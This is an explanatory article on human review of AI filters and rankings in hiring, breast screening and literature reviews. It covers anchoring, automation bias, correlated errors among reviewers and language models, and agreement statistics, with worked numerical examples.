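# Human review of AI filtering and ranking, and the independence of reviewers who see the model's output

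## How people are placed to check a filter or a ranking

Human review of AI filtering and ranking means having people check software that sorts a large pile of items before anyone has read them. Employers use such software on job applications, screening programmes on medical scans, public bodies on benefit claims and research teams on scientific papers. Only a small share of the items in these piles are the ones being looked for. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, looked at automated hiring in 2025 and 2026, and its *Key findings* include the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women in the Grampian region of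 Scotland. The share can be even smaller in a systematic review, which gathers all the research on one question. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) reused a review whose team had screened 21,116 records and kept 25.

### Filters, rankings and triage

A filter passes some items forward and sets the rest aside. The simplest version in hiring is the "kill question", a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, where the wrong answer ends the application. Other filters score each item and apply a cut-off. Sciurti and colleagues had small language models rate each paper from 0 to 100 for likely relevance, then tried cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75. Human screeners had passed 322 of the 21,116 records on title and abstract, and GPT-4o mini with a cut-off of 50 passed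 74.5% of those. The human screeners later dropped all but 25 of the 322, so most of the papers the model missed were ones they later rejected.

A ranking puts items in order without rejecting any, but it becomes a filter when the reader stops partway down, whether at a fixed cut-off or for lack of time. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts for 25 published health reviews whose lists of eligible studies they already knew. The top 15% contained 79.4% of the main reports of those studies. The lowest-placed main report ranked below 89% of the abstracts, so a team that wanted every eligible study would have had to read at least that many. A ranking can also place one item above another when the evidence does not separate them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordering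 candidates from assessing them, and recommends that a hiring tool show a tie or defer to a person in such cases.

Triage sorts items by how much human attention each will get. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one of thirteen breast-screening studies that Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) classify in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the model scored each mammogram (a breast X-ray) from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. In other schemes in the same collection, the model classified the lowest-scoring scans as normal and no human read them, which removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the queue. Triage of that kind includes a filter, as does the literature screening in *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, where a language model sorted abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person then read full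 abstracts at the top two levels and only titles at the next two.

### Why wrong exclusions are hard to see

People find out when a filter passes an item it should have stopped, because a hiring manager interviews the unqualified applicant or follow-up tests find no cancer in a flagged patient. Wrong exclusions, items the model set aside that should have gone forward, usually go unnoticed. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) describes this problem in older applicant-tracking systems, which look for exact keywords. Strict matching keeps out unsuitable people but also rejects suitable ones who describe the same skill in other words. Those errors go unrecorded because rejected candidates get no feedback. The paper's evidence is a simulation with differences of wording built in, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real employers lose suitable candidates this way.

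Two statistics describe the two errors. Precision is the share of passed items that are suitable, and an employer can work it out from the files already on the desk. Recall is the share of all suitable items that the filter passed on, and working that out requires someone to go and read rejected items. A filter with poor recall can therefore look excellent to everyone who works with its output. (Medical papers call this statistic sensitivity, and use "recall" for asking a screened woman to return for more tests. "Call-back" is the clearer word for that.)

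How long the error stays hidden depends on the field. A missed breast cancer may surface as an interval cancer, one that appears between two screening rounds, but this takes years. de Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three-year follow-up when they published, so they could not measure the true sensitivity of either the readers or the model. Sung and colleagues could see which studies had sunk to the bottom of the ranking only because human teams had already finished those reviews. Hiring usually has neither later follow-up nor a completed human review to compare against, so when a rejected applicant takes a job elsewhere, the employer does not find out whether the rejection was a mistake.

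### Who sees what, and when

A reviewer is a person who checks or repeats a decision. The value of that check depends a good deal on what the reviewer has already seen, and organisations arrange this in about six ways.

The strictest arrangement is blind parallel review. Two people judge the same items separately, without seeing the model's output or each other's opinion. They then compare their judgments and either discuss any disagreements or refer them to a third person. Literature screening has long worked like this. The JBI manual, a handbook for evidence reviews that UniSA Library quotes, requires two or more reviewers to select sources independently for any scoping review, a broad survey of a field. Covidence's *Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2025), a guide from a maker of screening software, explains that without blinding, a reviewer's preferences may influence what is included.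 Having two readers does not guarantee a blind review. Many countries have two people read every mammogram, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes that the second may or may not know what the first decided.

In hiring, the model-first arrangement is much more common. The tool scores the candidates, and a manager chooses among them with the scores visible on a dashboard. In the breast screening equivalent, software marks the mammogram while the radiologist reads it. The marks don't count as a separate reading, and the radiologist can ignore them. This arrangement is inexpensive and quick, but it leaves only one judgment on record, so nobody can reconstruct what the person would have decided alone. A count of overrides includes only the cases where reviewers still disagreed with the model after seeing its answer.

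The Grampian study reversed the order, with people judging the scans before they saw the model's output. Two people read each mammogram, and arbitrators settled any disagreements. After that, the readers saw the model's output only for scans that it had flagged and they had not called back, which was the case for 1,345 women. A further round of human review called back 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Because the first judgments were already on file, de Vries and colleagues could count exactly what the model had added. The process increased the reading work by about 6%. Readers were never told when the model had not flagged the scan of a woman they had called back, so the model could add call-backs but not prevent them.

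A model can also replace one of two separate readers. One radiologist reads the scan, the model scores it, and a second radiologist reads it if the two results differ. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two versions of this design. In one, any agreement between the radiologist and the model settles the case. In the other, agreement settles it only when both results are negative. Under both rules, a cancer that both the radiologist and the model miss gets no further review. Another design has no second radiologist and calls a woman back if either the radiologist or the model finds something.

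Much of the research on this arrangement does not show how a second radiologist would behave when they can see the model's output. In three of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected, the researchers simulated the model's part on old scans and took the deciding opinion from the original records. The radiologists who gave those opinions had never seen a model's output. These simulations can still estimate how many cases would need a second radiologist.

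Some organisations review only the items that the AI passes, either by choice or because they drift into it. *Individual versus group-based interventions*, a review of exercise programmes, chose this approach for part of its screening. People read the 3,152 records that a machine-learning tool put forward, and the tool excluded the other 3,065. In a case in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the practice seems unintended. A hiring tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, and contrasts it with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers before deciding. The two processes could look identical on paper, since a human clicks "reject" in both. It is unclear how common rubber-stamping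 is. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is based on more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk, and the ICO states that it was not an audit.

Last, people can judge a sample of the items themselves and compare their answers with the model's. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that several people independently screen 10–20% of the records and settle their differences to produce a benchmark for the software. If the software does badly on the benchmark, the team can stop there. If it does well, three language models screen the remaining records, and a person decides only where the three do not all agree. No person reads the remaining records that all three models reject, so the sample has to be good enough to show whether those rejections can be trusted.

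### Why reviewers end up agreeing with a model

A reviewer may give the same answer as the model because the model is right. Agreement can also have other causes, and a remedy for one of them will not fix another.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgment, even when the first answer is wrong. The answer need not come from a machine. A radiologist who knows her colleague's reading can anchor on that just as well. For numerical judgments, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain a common measure called the weight of advice:

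weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells in an image at 40%, sees 60% from the model, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the model's figure, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it outright. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. It also requires a first estimate, which reviewers don't give when they see the model's output first.

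Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) instead distinguishes a weak form from a strong one, which matters more for assigning blame. In the weak form, the person never consults contrary evidence that was readily available, as when a manager never opens the answers of a candidate the system marked red. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the manager reads the answers, finds them good and still rejects the candidate because of the colour. Some researchers count anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias, but it is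 useful to separate the two, because hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has committed to one prevents anchoring but does not stop a reviewer from deferring to the machine once its answer appears.

Tired reviewers miss things even when they work without a model, so errors late in a shift are not by themselves evidence of bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists fatigue among several practical obstacles in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), along with too little time and too little authority. An official who spots an error but fears the consequences of overruling the system has made no mistake of judgment, so training her to think more critically would not address the problem.

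Reasonable reliance is the hardest case to distinguish from bias, because moving towards a model's answer is sensible if the model is usually right. Rosbach and colleagues cite work holding that it is generally rational to give advice a weight of about 0.5 when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and other work finding that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. By that standard, people often rely on advice too little. Romeo and Conti define appropriate reliance as following the system when its information is accurate and not otherwise. This is a good goal, but a reviewer can't apply it without some way of knowing whether the information is accurate. To separate sensible reliance from bias, researchers need items on which the model is wrong and the person would have been right without it.

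A reviewer can have good reason to rely on a model and still catch few of its errors. If she defers to the model because it is right 95% of the time, she will also accept most of its mistakes in the other 5%, which are the cases the employer or hospital appointed her to catch.

### A hiring round in numbers

Take an invented employer that receives 10,000 applications. Its filter rejects 6,000 of them, and 300 of those 6,000 are wrong exclusions.

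## What a second reviewer adds, in probability

Suppose the employer asks someone to read all 6,000 rejected applications without seeing the filter's scores. This blind reviewer misses 20% of the 300 people who should have gone forward, so 240 get back into the process and 60 do not. A second blind reviewer then reads the same pile and also misses 20%, and either reviewer can put an applicant back. How many of the 60 the second reviewer finds depends on whether the two of them tend to miss the same people. (The employer and its numbers are imaginary, so what follows from them is arithmetic, not measurement.)

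### The chance of a shared miss

Two reviewers are independent if, among items of the same true class, one being wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. The class here is people who deserved to go forward. If one reviewer misses such a person with probability p1 and the other with probability p2, then under independence:

chance that both miss = p1 × p2

For the employer, that is 20% of 20%, or 4%. The pair misses 12 of the 300, and the second reviewer recovers 48 people.

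If the reviewers' errors tend to fall on the same people, this product is too low. To see by how much, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A score like this has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation between the two scores, r, is the actual rate of shared misses minus p1 × p2, divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. Rearranging gives:

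chance that both miss = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

| Correlation r | Missed by both, of 300 | Recovered by the second reviewer, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 24 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 |

The correlation can also be negative, meaning each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. At a correlation of −0.25, this pair would miss nobody.

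A small correlation increases shared errors proportionally more when errors are rare. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital that compares its clinicians with a language model on 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of cases, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so their total error rates are 9.5% and 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about seven cases instead of fifteen. Shared errors are therefore 2.1 times as common as independence predicts, yet the formula gives an r of only about 0.10.

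The same example shows why it matters which cases a reviewer is tested on. The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of all cases but in 20% of the cases where the model is wrong (1.5 out of 7.5). A person who checks a filter's rejections has to be good at judging the applications the filter got wrong, and a test on ordinary applications would probably overstate her ability to do that. For the imaginary employer, the 20% miss rate applies to the 300. Real figures like these are scarce. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to audit shared errors before adopting a model, and they know of no published breakdown for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

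### Hard items are hard for everyone

Reviewers who never meet can still miss the same items. Software engineers debated a similar problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

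Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not guarantee that. Take one input, and let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to:

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

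The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so independence requires practically all inputs to be equally hard. They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected under independence, although neither coin affects the other.

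The same thing happens to the employer's two blind reviewers if some of the 300 are harder to recognise than others. Say 150 are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 150 are hard, perhaps because their experience is listed under unfamiliar job titles, and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 60 people, but the pair now misses 19 instead of 12.

With very reliable components, the gap grows much larger. Eckhardt and Lee took programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and calculated how many it would take to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. It would take five if the programs failed independently, and seventeen under an uneven pattern of difficulty that they considered reasonable. They also found that on an input where more than half of all programmers would go wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

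They had to assume those patterns because there was hardly any data. A year later, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* provided some. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote the same program for a simulated anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

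Some of the mistakes were nearly identical. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Shared teaching at one university does not seem to explain the pattern, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. The students also gave very similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest.

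The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it. The result does at least show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent. Similarly, a 2024 mammography study cited by Amoei and colleagues found that lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

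Having reviewers use different methods may help more than just having them work separately. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. They showed that this lowers the chance of joint failure, in principle even below the rate expected if the teams failed independently. In hiring, a second reviewer might look at a work sample while the first reads the CV.

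### When both reviewers have seen the model's answer

Now let the employer's reviewers see the filter's decision. Each of the 300 carries the label "reject", and for these people the label is always wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts it without further thought with probability a, and otherwise judges as she would alone, missing a share q. She catches a wrong exclusion only if she neither defers nor misses it:

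chance of catching a wrong exclusion = (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q at 0.2 and a at 0.5, she catches 40% of them and misses the other 180. A blind reviewer would have missed 60.

The benefit of a second anchored reviewer depends on whether the two defer on the same cases. If they defer independently, both miss 60% of 60%, which is 108 people. If they defer on the same cases, they both miss 150 people by deferring and 4% of the other 150, for a total of 156. This corresponds to an r of about 0.67 in the shared-miss formula. Either way, the pair does worse than one person who never saw the label. A third anchored reviewer who also deferred independently would reduce the 108 to 65, still worse than that one person. If everyone defers on the same cases, no number of reviewers can reduce the total below 150. Real deference probably lies between the two patterns, since both reviewers see the same score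 and a very low one is likely to sway them both.

Deferring half the time is a lot, and experiments are needed to find how often people do it. But the anchored pair does worse than the single blind reviewer even at lower rates, once a exceeds 0.31 if the two reviewers defer on unrelated cases, or 0.17 if they defer on the same ones.

The model also assumes that a reviewer is as likely to defer on an easy case as on a hard one. She might well lean on the label more when she is unsure, or wave through the cases that look obvious. The split into 150 easy and 150 hard applicants gives a way to test how much this matters, keeping average deference at 50%:

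| How often reviewers defer | One anchored reviewer misses | Two miss, deferring on unrelated cases | Two miss, deferring on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all cases | 180 | 110 | 159 |
| 30% on easy cases, 70% on hard | 171 | 114 | 156 |
| 70% on easy cases, 30% on hard | 189 | 121 | 163 |

Deferring mainly on hard cases adds fewer misses for a single reviewer, because she would have missed many of those people anyway. An otherwise independent pair misses slightly more people, because both reviewers' misses are concentrated in one group. The assumption changes the totals by about a dozen at most, and every pair in the table still misses far more than 60.

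Deference also reduces the number of unsuitable applicants sent forward, which this arithmetic leaves out. The filter was right about the other 5,700 rejected applicants. A blind reviewer who wrongly put back 5% of them would send 285 unsuitable people forward, and a reviewer who deferred half the time would send half as many. Two independent blind reviewers, either of whom can put someone back, would send about 556. An employer that finds interviews expensive might reasonably care about the extra interviews.

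Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, avoid assuming any rule for deference. They consider a radiologist reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, and split her misses by what the software did:

chance she misses a cancer = (her miss rate when the software finds it × how often it does) + (her miss rate when the software fails × how often it fails)

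A trial can estimate these two miss rates without explaining them. Only the second matters for a pile of wrongly rejected applicants, and the anchoring model is a guess at its size. Strigini and colleagues warn that cancer was much more common among the cases in the trial of this software than in the screened population, which may change how readers behave. Reviewers might also behave differently if an employer tests them on a pile full of good candidates.

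### The effective number of reviewers

With more than two reviewers, it helps to express the overlap as a single number. If k reviewers' errors all correlate with each other at r, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of a smaller, independent group:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At r = 0 this equals k, and at r = 1 it equals 1 however many reviewers there are. As k grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

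Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31), and adding more models of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

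Some of these errors might be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The models also don't seem to make errors mainly on the items people find hard. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, and their majority vote was about 94% accurate, while the models' actual majority vote was 72% accurate. The level of human disagreement on each item explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer division. Panels of ten human labels had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, but this estimate is rough because Kohli drew the labels from pooled totals and did not follow individual annotators.

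The effective number can't be used to calculate the chance of a shared miss, which needs the earlier formula, or to predict how often a majority vote will be right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models picked the better of two chatbot answers. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an effective number of 1.41, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had a higher effective number, 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time.

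### Checking one model with another

A second model is a cheap way to recheck 6,000 rejections, but there is little good evidence that choosing one from a different company provides an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where chance would give a third. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies.

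Hossain and colleagues found something similar in much newer models. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If that correlation held in hiring, and two models each rejected 20% of suitable applicants, the second would also reject about 65 of every 100 people the first had wrongly rejected, compared with 20 if their errors were independent. Part of the 0.56 could come from mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong entry makes every accurate model look wrong. Models this accurate make few other errors, so those mistakes would make up a larger share of the errors counted.

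Pairing a strong model with a weak one reduces the overlap in their errors. In the same experiment, errors correlated at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would also raise many false alarms. Using a different type of automated judge, such as a decision model, may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models, but could not separate the possible causes.

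One cause is knowledge missing from all the models. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs in short programs and had four models review each program five times. One bug broke a rule about which medical code can be used as a patient's main diagnosis, and all twenty reviews missed it. Another swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which Gemini caught every time and the other three models never caught. The test was tiny and contrived, and two of the four models came from the same family, but it shows how a different model can help with one gap and not with another.

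Shared errors also weaken the usual ways of combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Literature-screening schemes that send a person only the papers on which several models disagree have a related weakness, because nobody reads the relevant papers that all the models miss.

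For rejected applicants, trying another employer may not help. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked the same CVs with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen at random. Comparing with random choice exaggerates the harm, since 20 careful employers would also reject many of the same unsuitable applicants.

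Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that if checkers share a lasting bias, a system that counts each agreement as fresh evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Repeatedly asking whether the label is right may never expose the error, but asking for a new label can, under conditions the paper sets out. For the employer, asking for a new label means giving the second model the application without the first model's verdict.

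A person may still be a better second check than another model of similar accuracy. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written medical cases, in which the models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled the physicians' errors. Job applications could be different, but the result gives the employer some reason to have a person read the 6,000, as long as she reads them before she sees the scores.

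## Measuring agreement and independence

Suppose two people have read the employer's 6,000 rejected applications, and the employer wants to know how far to trust them. Counting how often they agreed is easy, and reports on screening often include such a statistic. Finding out whether they are independent takes more work and requires records that many teams do not keep.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

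Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. It can be high for no good reason when one answer is rare: two people who each reject 95% of applications at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each pass 50 of 100 applications. They both pass 45 and both reject 45, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had passed half the applications at random, they would be expected to both pass a quarter and both reject a quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.50 = 0.50), which is 0.80.

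In another pile of 100 applications, few people are suitable. Each reviewer passes 7, including 2 whom both pass, and they both reject 88. They still agree on 90 applications, but chance agreement is now 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.87, and kappa falls to 0.23. The drop reflects real disagreement here, because the reviewers pass 12 people between them but agree on only 2 of those, though such a drop is sometimes treated as a flaw in the statistic.

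The same thing happens in practice. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two people graded photographs of patients' eyes and agreed on 92.8% of them, but their kappa was only 0.52. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists the customary 1977 labels for kappa: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". By those labels, 90% agreement is substantial in the first pile of applications and fair in the second, so comparing kappas from piles with different shares of suitable people is risky.

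Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are also common. Alpha calculates chance agreement from both reviewers' pooled answers, and it can handle more than two reviewers, missing judgments and ordered scales. For the second pile it gives 0.24, almost the same as kappa. AC1 gives 0.89 for the same 100 applications because its estimate of chance agreement is small when one answer dominates. It therefore attributes less of the reviewers' agreement on the many rejections to chance.

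### People who copy the same model agree

Independence depends on whether two people are wrong about the same items, and kappa, alpha and AC1 can't measure this because they don't use the right answers. If two managers accept all 10,000 of the filter's decisions, they agree perfectly and all three statistics equal 1. If the managers look only at the 6,000 rejections and uphold every one, kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *From risk classification to clinical action* had this problem with two blinded reviewers, whose ratings on some questions never varied.

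Partial copying is harder to spot. The employer's two blind reviewers each miss 20% of the 300 suitable people and wrongly put back 5% of the other 5,700. The table compares them with an equally skilled pair who see the filter's label and both defer to it on the same half of the pile.

| | Blind pair | Pair that defers on the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 89.4% | 94.7% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.37 |
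| Suitable people recovered, of 300 | 288 | 144 |

An employer that chose its procedure by agreement would choose the pair that recovers half as many people.

In text-labelling experiments, people agree more with a model when they see its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the average similarity between experts' labels and a language model's was 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations. People who saw a model's suggestions adopted them heavily, and the model's measured performance rose when their labels served as the answer key. The experiment also included questions with a clear answer to check that people understood the task. The failure rate on these did not change significantly,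 so such checks would not have revealed the suggestions' influence.

An answer key made by correcting a model's output can greatly overstate that model's accuracy. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had five trained students mark the grammar of 360 sentences, either from scratch or by correcting a program's output. One program, Turbo, linked and labelled 82.3% of words correctly when scored against the key made from scratch, and 89.2% when scored against the key made by correcting Turbo. For each sentence, a student who had not worked on it then judged the differences without knowing where each version came from. These judges preferred the from-scratch version for 64% of the disputed parts of speech, and for 85% where the corrector had approved a choice by Turbo that another program had not made. Where both programs had made the same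 choice, the judges showed no clear preference on parts of speech.

Higher agreement can also mean that the suggestions are good. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggested labels were more accurate and agreed with each other more, and they corrected many of the suggestions. In one task in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), people who saw suggestions agreed with each other more than people who did not, by about 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha. But a person with suggestions and a person without them agreed as well as two people without them, which suggests that the suggestions had not pulled anyone far from their own view. An employer could check for this influence in the same way by keeping a few reviewers who never see the filter's scores.

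Kappa is much more informative when the second reviewer works blind. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a language model sorted chatbot replies by how they handled disagreement, and an expert labelled 320 of them as a check. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. These figures are much lower than those some model-first projects report, but the agreement could not have come from copying.

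### The review with a kappa of 0.995

Wiśniewski, Szczupak and colleagues (2026), in *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, studied how medical papers describe success in spinal cord stimulation, an implanted treatment for chronic pain. Their search found 5,719 records. GPT-5.5 Thinking helped make a first decision on whether to keep each one, and two authors independently checked every decision. One author changed 4 decisions and the other changed 9 different ones, so they disagreed on 13 records and agreed on 99.77%, with a reported kappa of 0.995.

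The arithmetic is correct. The final split was 3,687 records kept and 2,032 set aside, which puts chance agreement at about 0.54, and 13 disagreements in 5,719 barely reduce kappa. But both authors started from the model's 5,719 answers, and each agreed with the model more often (99.93% and 99.84%) than they agreed with each other. Their task was to decide whether to change the model's decisions, and kappa for that question is −0.001, about the level expected by chance.

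Wiśniewski and colleagues attribute the high agreement to most records requiring only a simple choice to keep or exclude them. They may be right, since a good model with clear criteria would leave reviewers little to change. But two reviewers who skimmed the list and approved nearly everything would have produced the same kappa.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The lack of overlap between the two authors' changes is more informative than the kappa. Ecologists use overlap to count animals they can't see, in a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the pond. With n1 fish in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is:

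total = n1 × n2 / m

The method used to estimate fish populations can also estimate the number of errors. The employer's two blind reviewers each find 240 wrong exclusions, and 192 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 240 × 240 / 192, or 300, which is correct. The employer didn't need to know the total in advance, but it did need the two reviewers to be independent and someone to confirm that the people on the lists were suitable.

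If some applicants are harder to recognise than others, both reviewers find the easy ones and the estimate is too low. With the earlier split into 150 easy and 150 hard cases, the lists share 199 names and the estimate is 290. The reviewers have found 281 people between them, so the employer would think 9 were left when there were 19. Shared deference lowers the estimate much more. The pair that defers on the same half of the pile finds 120 people each, with 96 in common, which gives an estimate of 150. They have found 144 people between them, so the employer would think it had missed 6 when it had missed 156.

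For the spinal cord review, the formula would divide by zero because the two authors' changes never overlapped. Chapman's correction avoids that by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If all 13 changes were model errors that the authors found independently, the estimated total is (5 × 10 / 1) − 1, or 49 errors. The authors would then have left 36 in place, and each of them would have caught fewer than one error in five. This estimate is extremely uncertain, with a standard error of 30. Under the same assumptions, if the total were below 19, the chance of the two lists having no errors in common would be under 5%. The lack of overlap sets no upper limit on the total, since even with 500 errors the lists would have none in common 93% of the time.

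A more basic problem is that the paper does not give the direction of each change, so anywhere from none to all of the 13 could be model errors. The authors discussed the 13 records and kept them all in the review. The model was therefore wrong about any record it had rejected and an author restored, but right about any record it had kept and an author removed, because the discussion reversed that removal. The 49 illustrates how many errors could go undetected at a kappa of 0.995, and should not be quoted as an estimate for this review.

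Wiśniewski and colleagues published their counts, but four other teams kept incomplete records of their reviewers' decisions. Silcău, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Premature Ovarian Insufficiency in Primary Care*, had planned to report kappa at every stage, but they did not keep the two reviewers' separate decisions on their 806 records. They could calculate it only for a re-check of 38 records, where it was 0.84, and for 25 full papers, where it was 0.68. The 38 came from a batch that the team had handled inconsistently the first time, so they may not represent the rest. *Parameter-level comparison of artificial intelligence and manual cephalometric measurements* archived only final decisions, so kappa could not be calculated. *A scoping review on the economic burden of falls among older adults* has answers missing from its log, and its kappa of about 0.40 depends on an assumption about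 them. The surviving records for *Computational Discovery of Plant-Derived Peptides with Therapeutic Potential* do not show whether the reviewers worked independently.

A better design is to hide the model's answers from reviewers, which takes little extra effort. For *A decade of artificial intelligence research in ophthalmology*, GPT-5-mini screened the literature, and pairs of reviewers then judged 200 randomly chosen papers without seeing its answers. Those answers could not influence the reviewers' decisions, so the two could be compared.

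### The paired-error table

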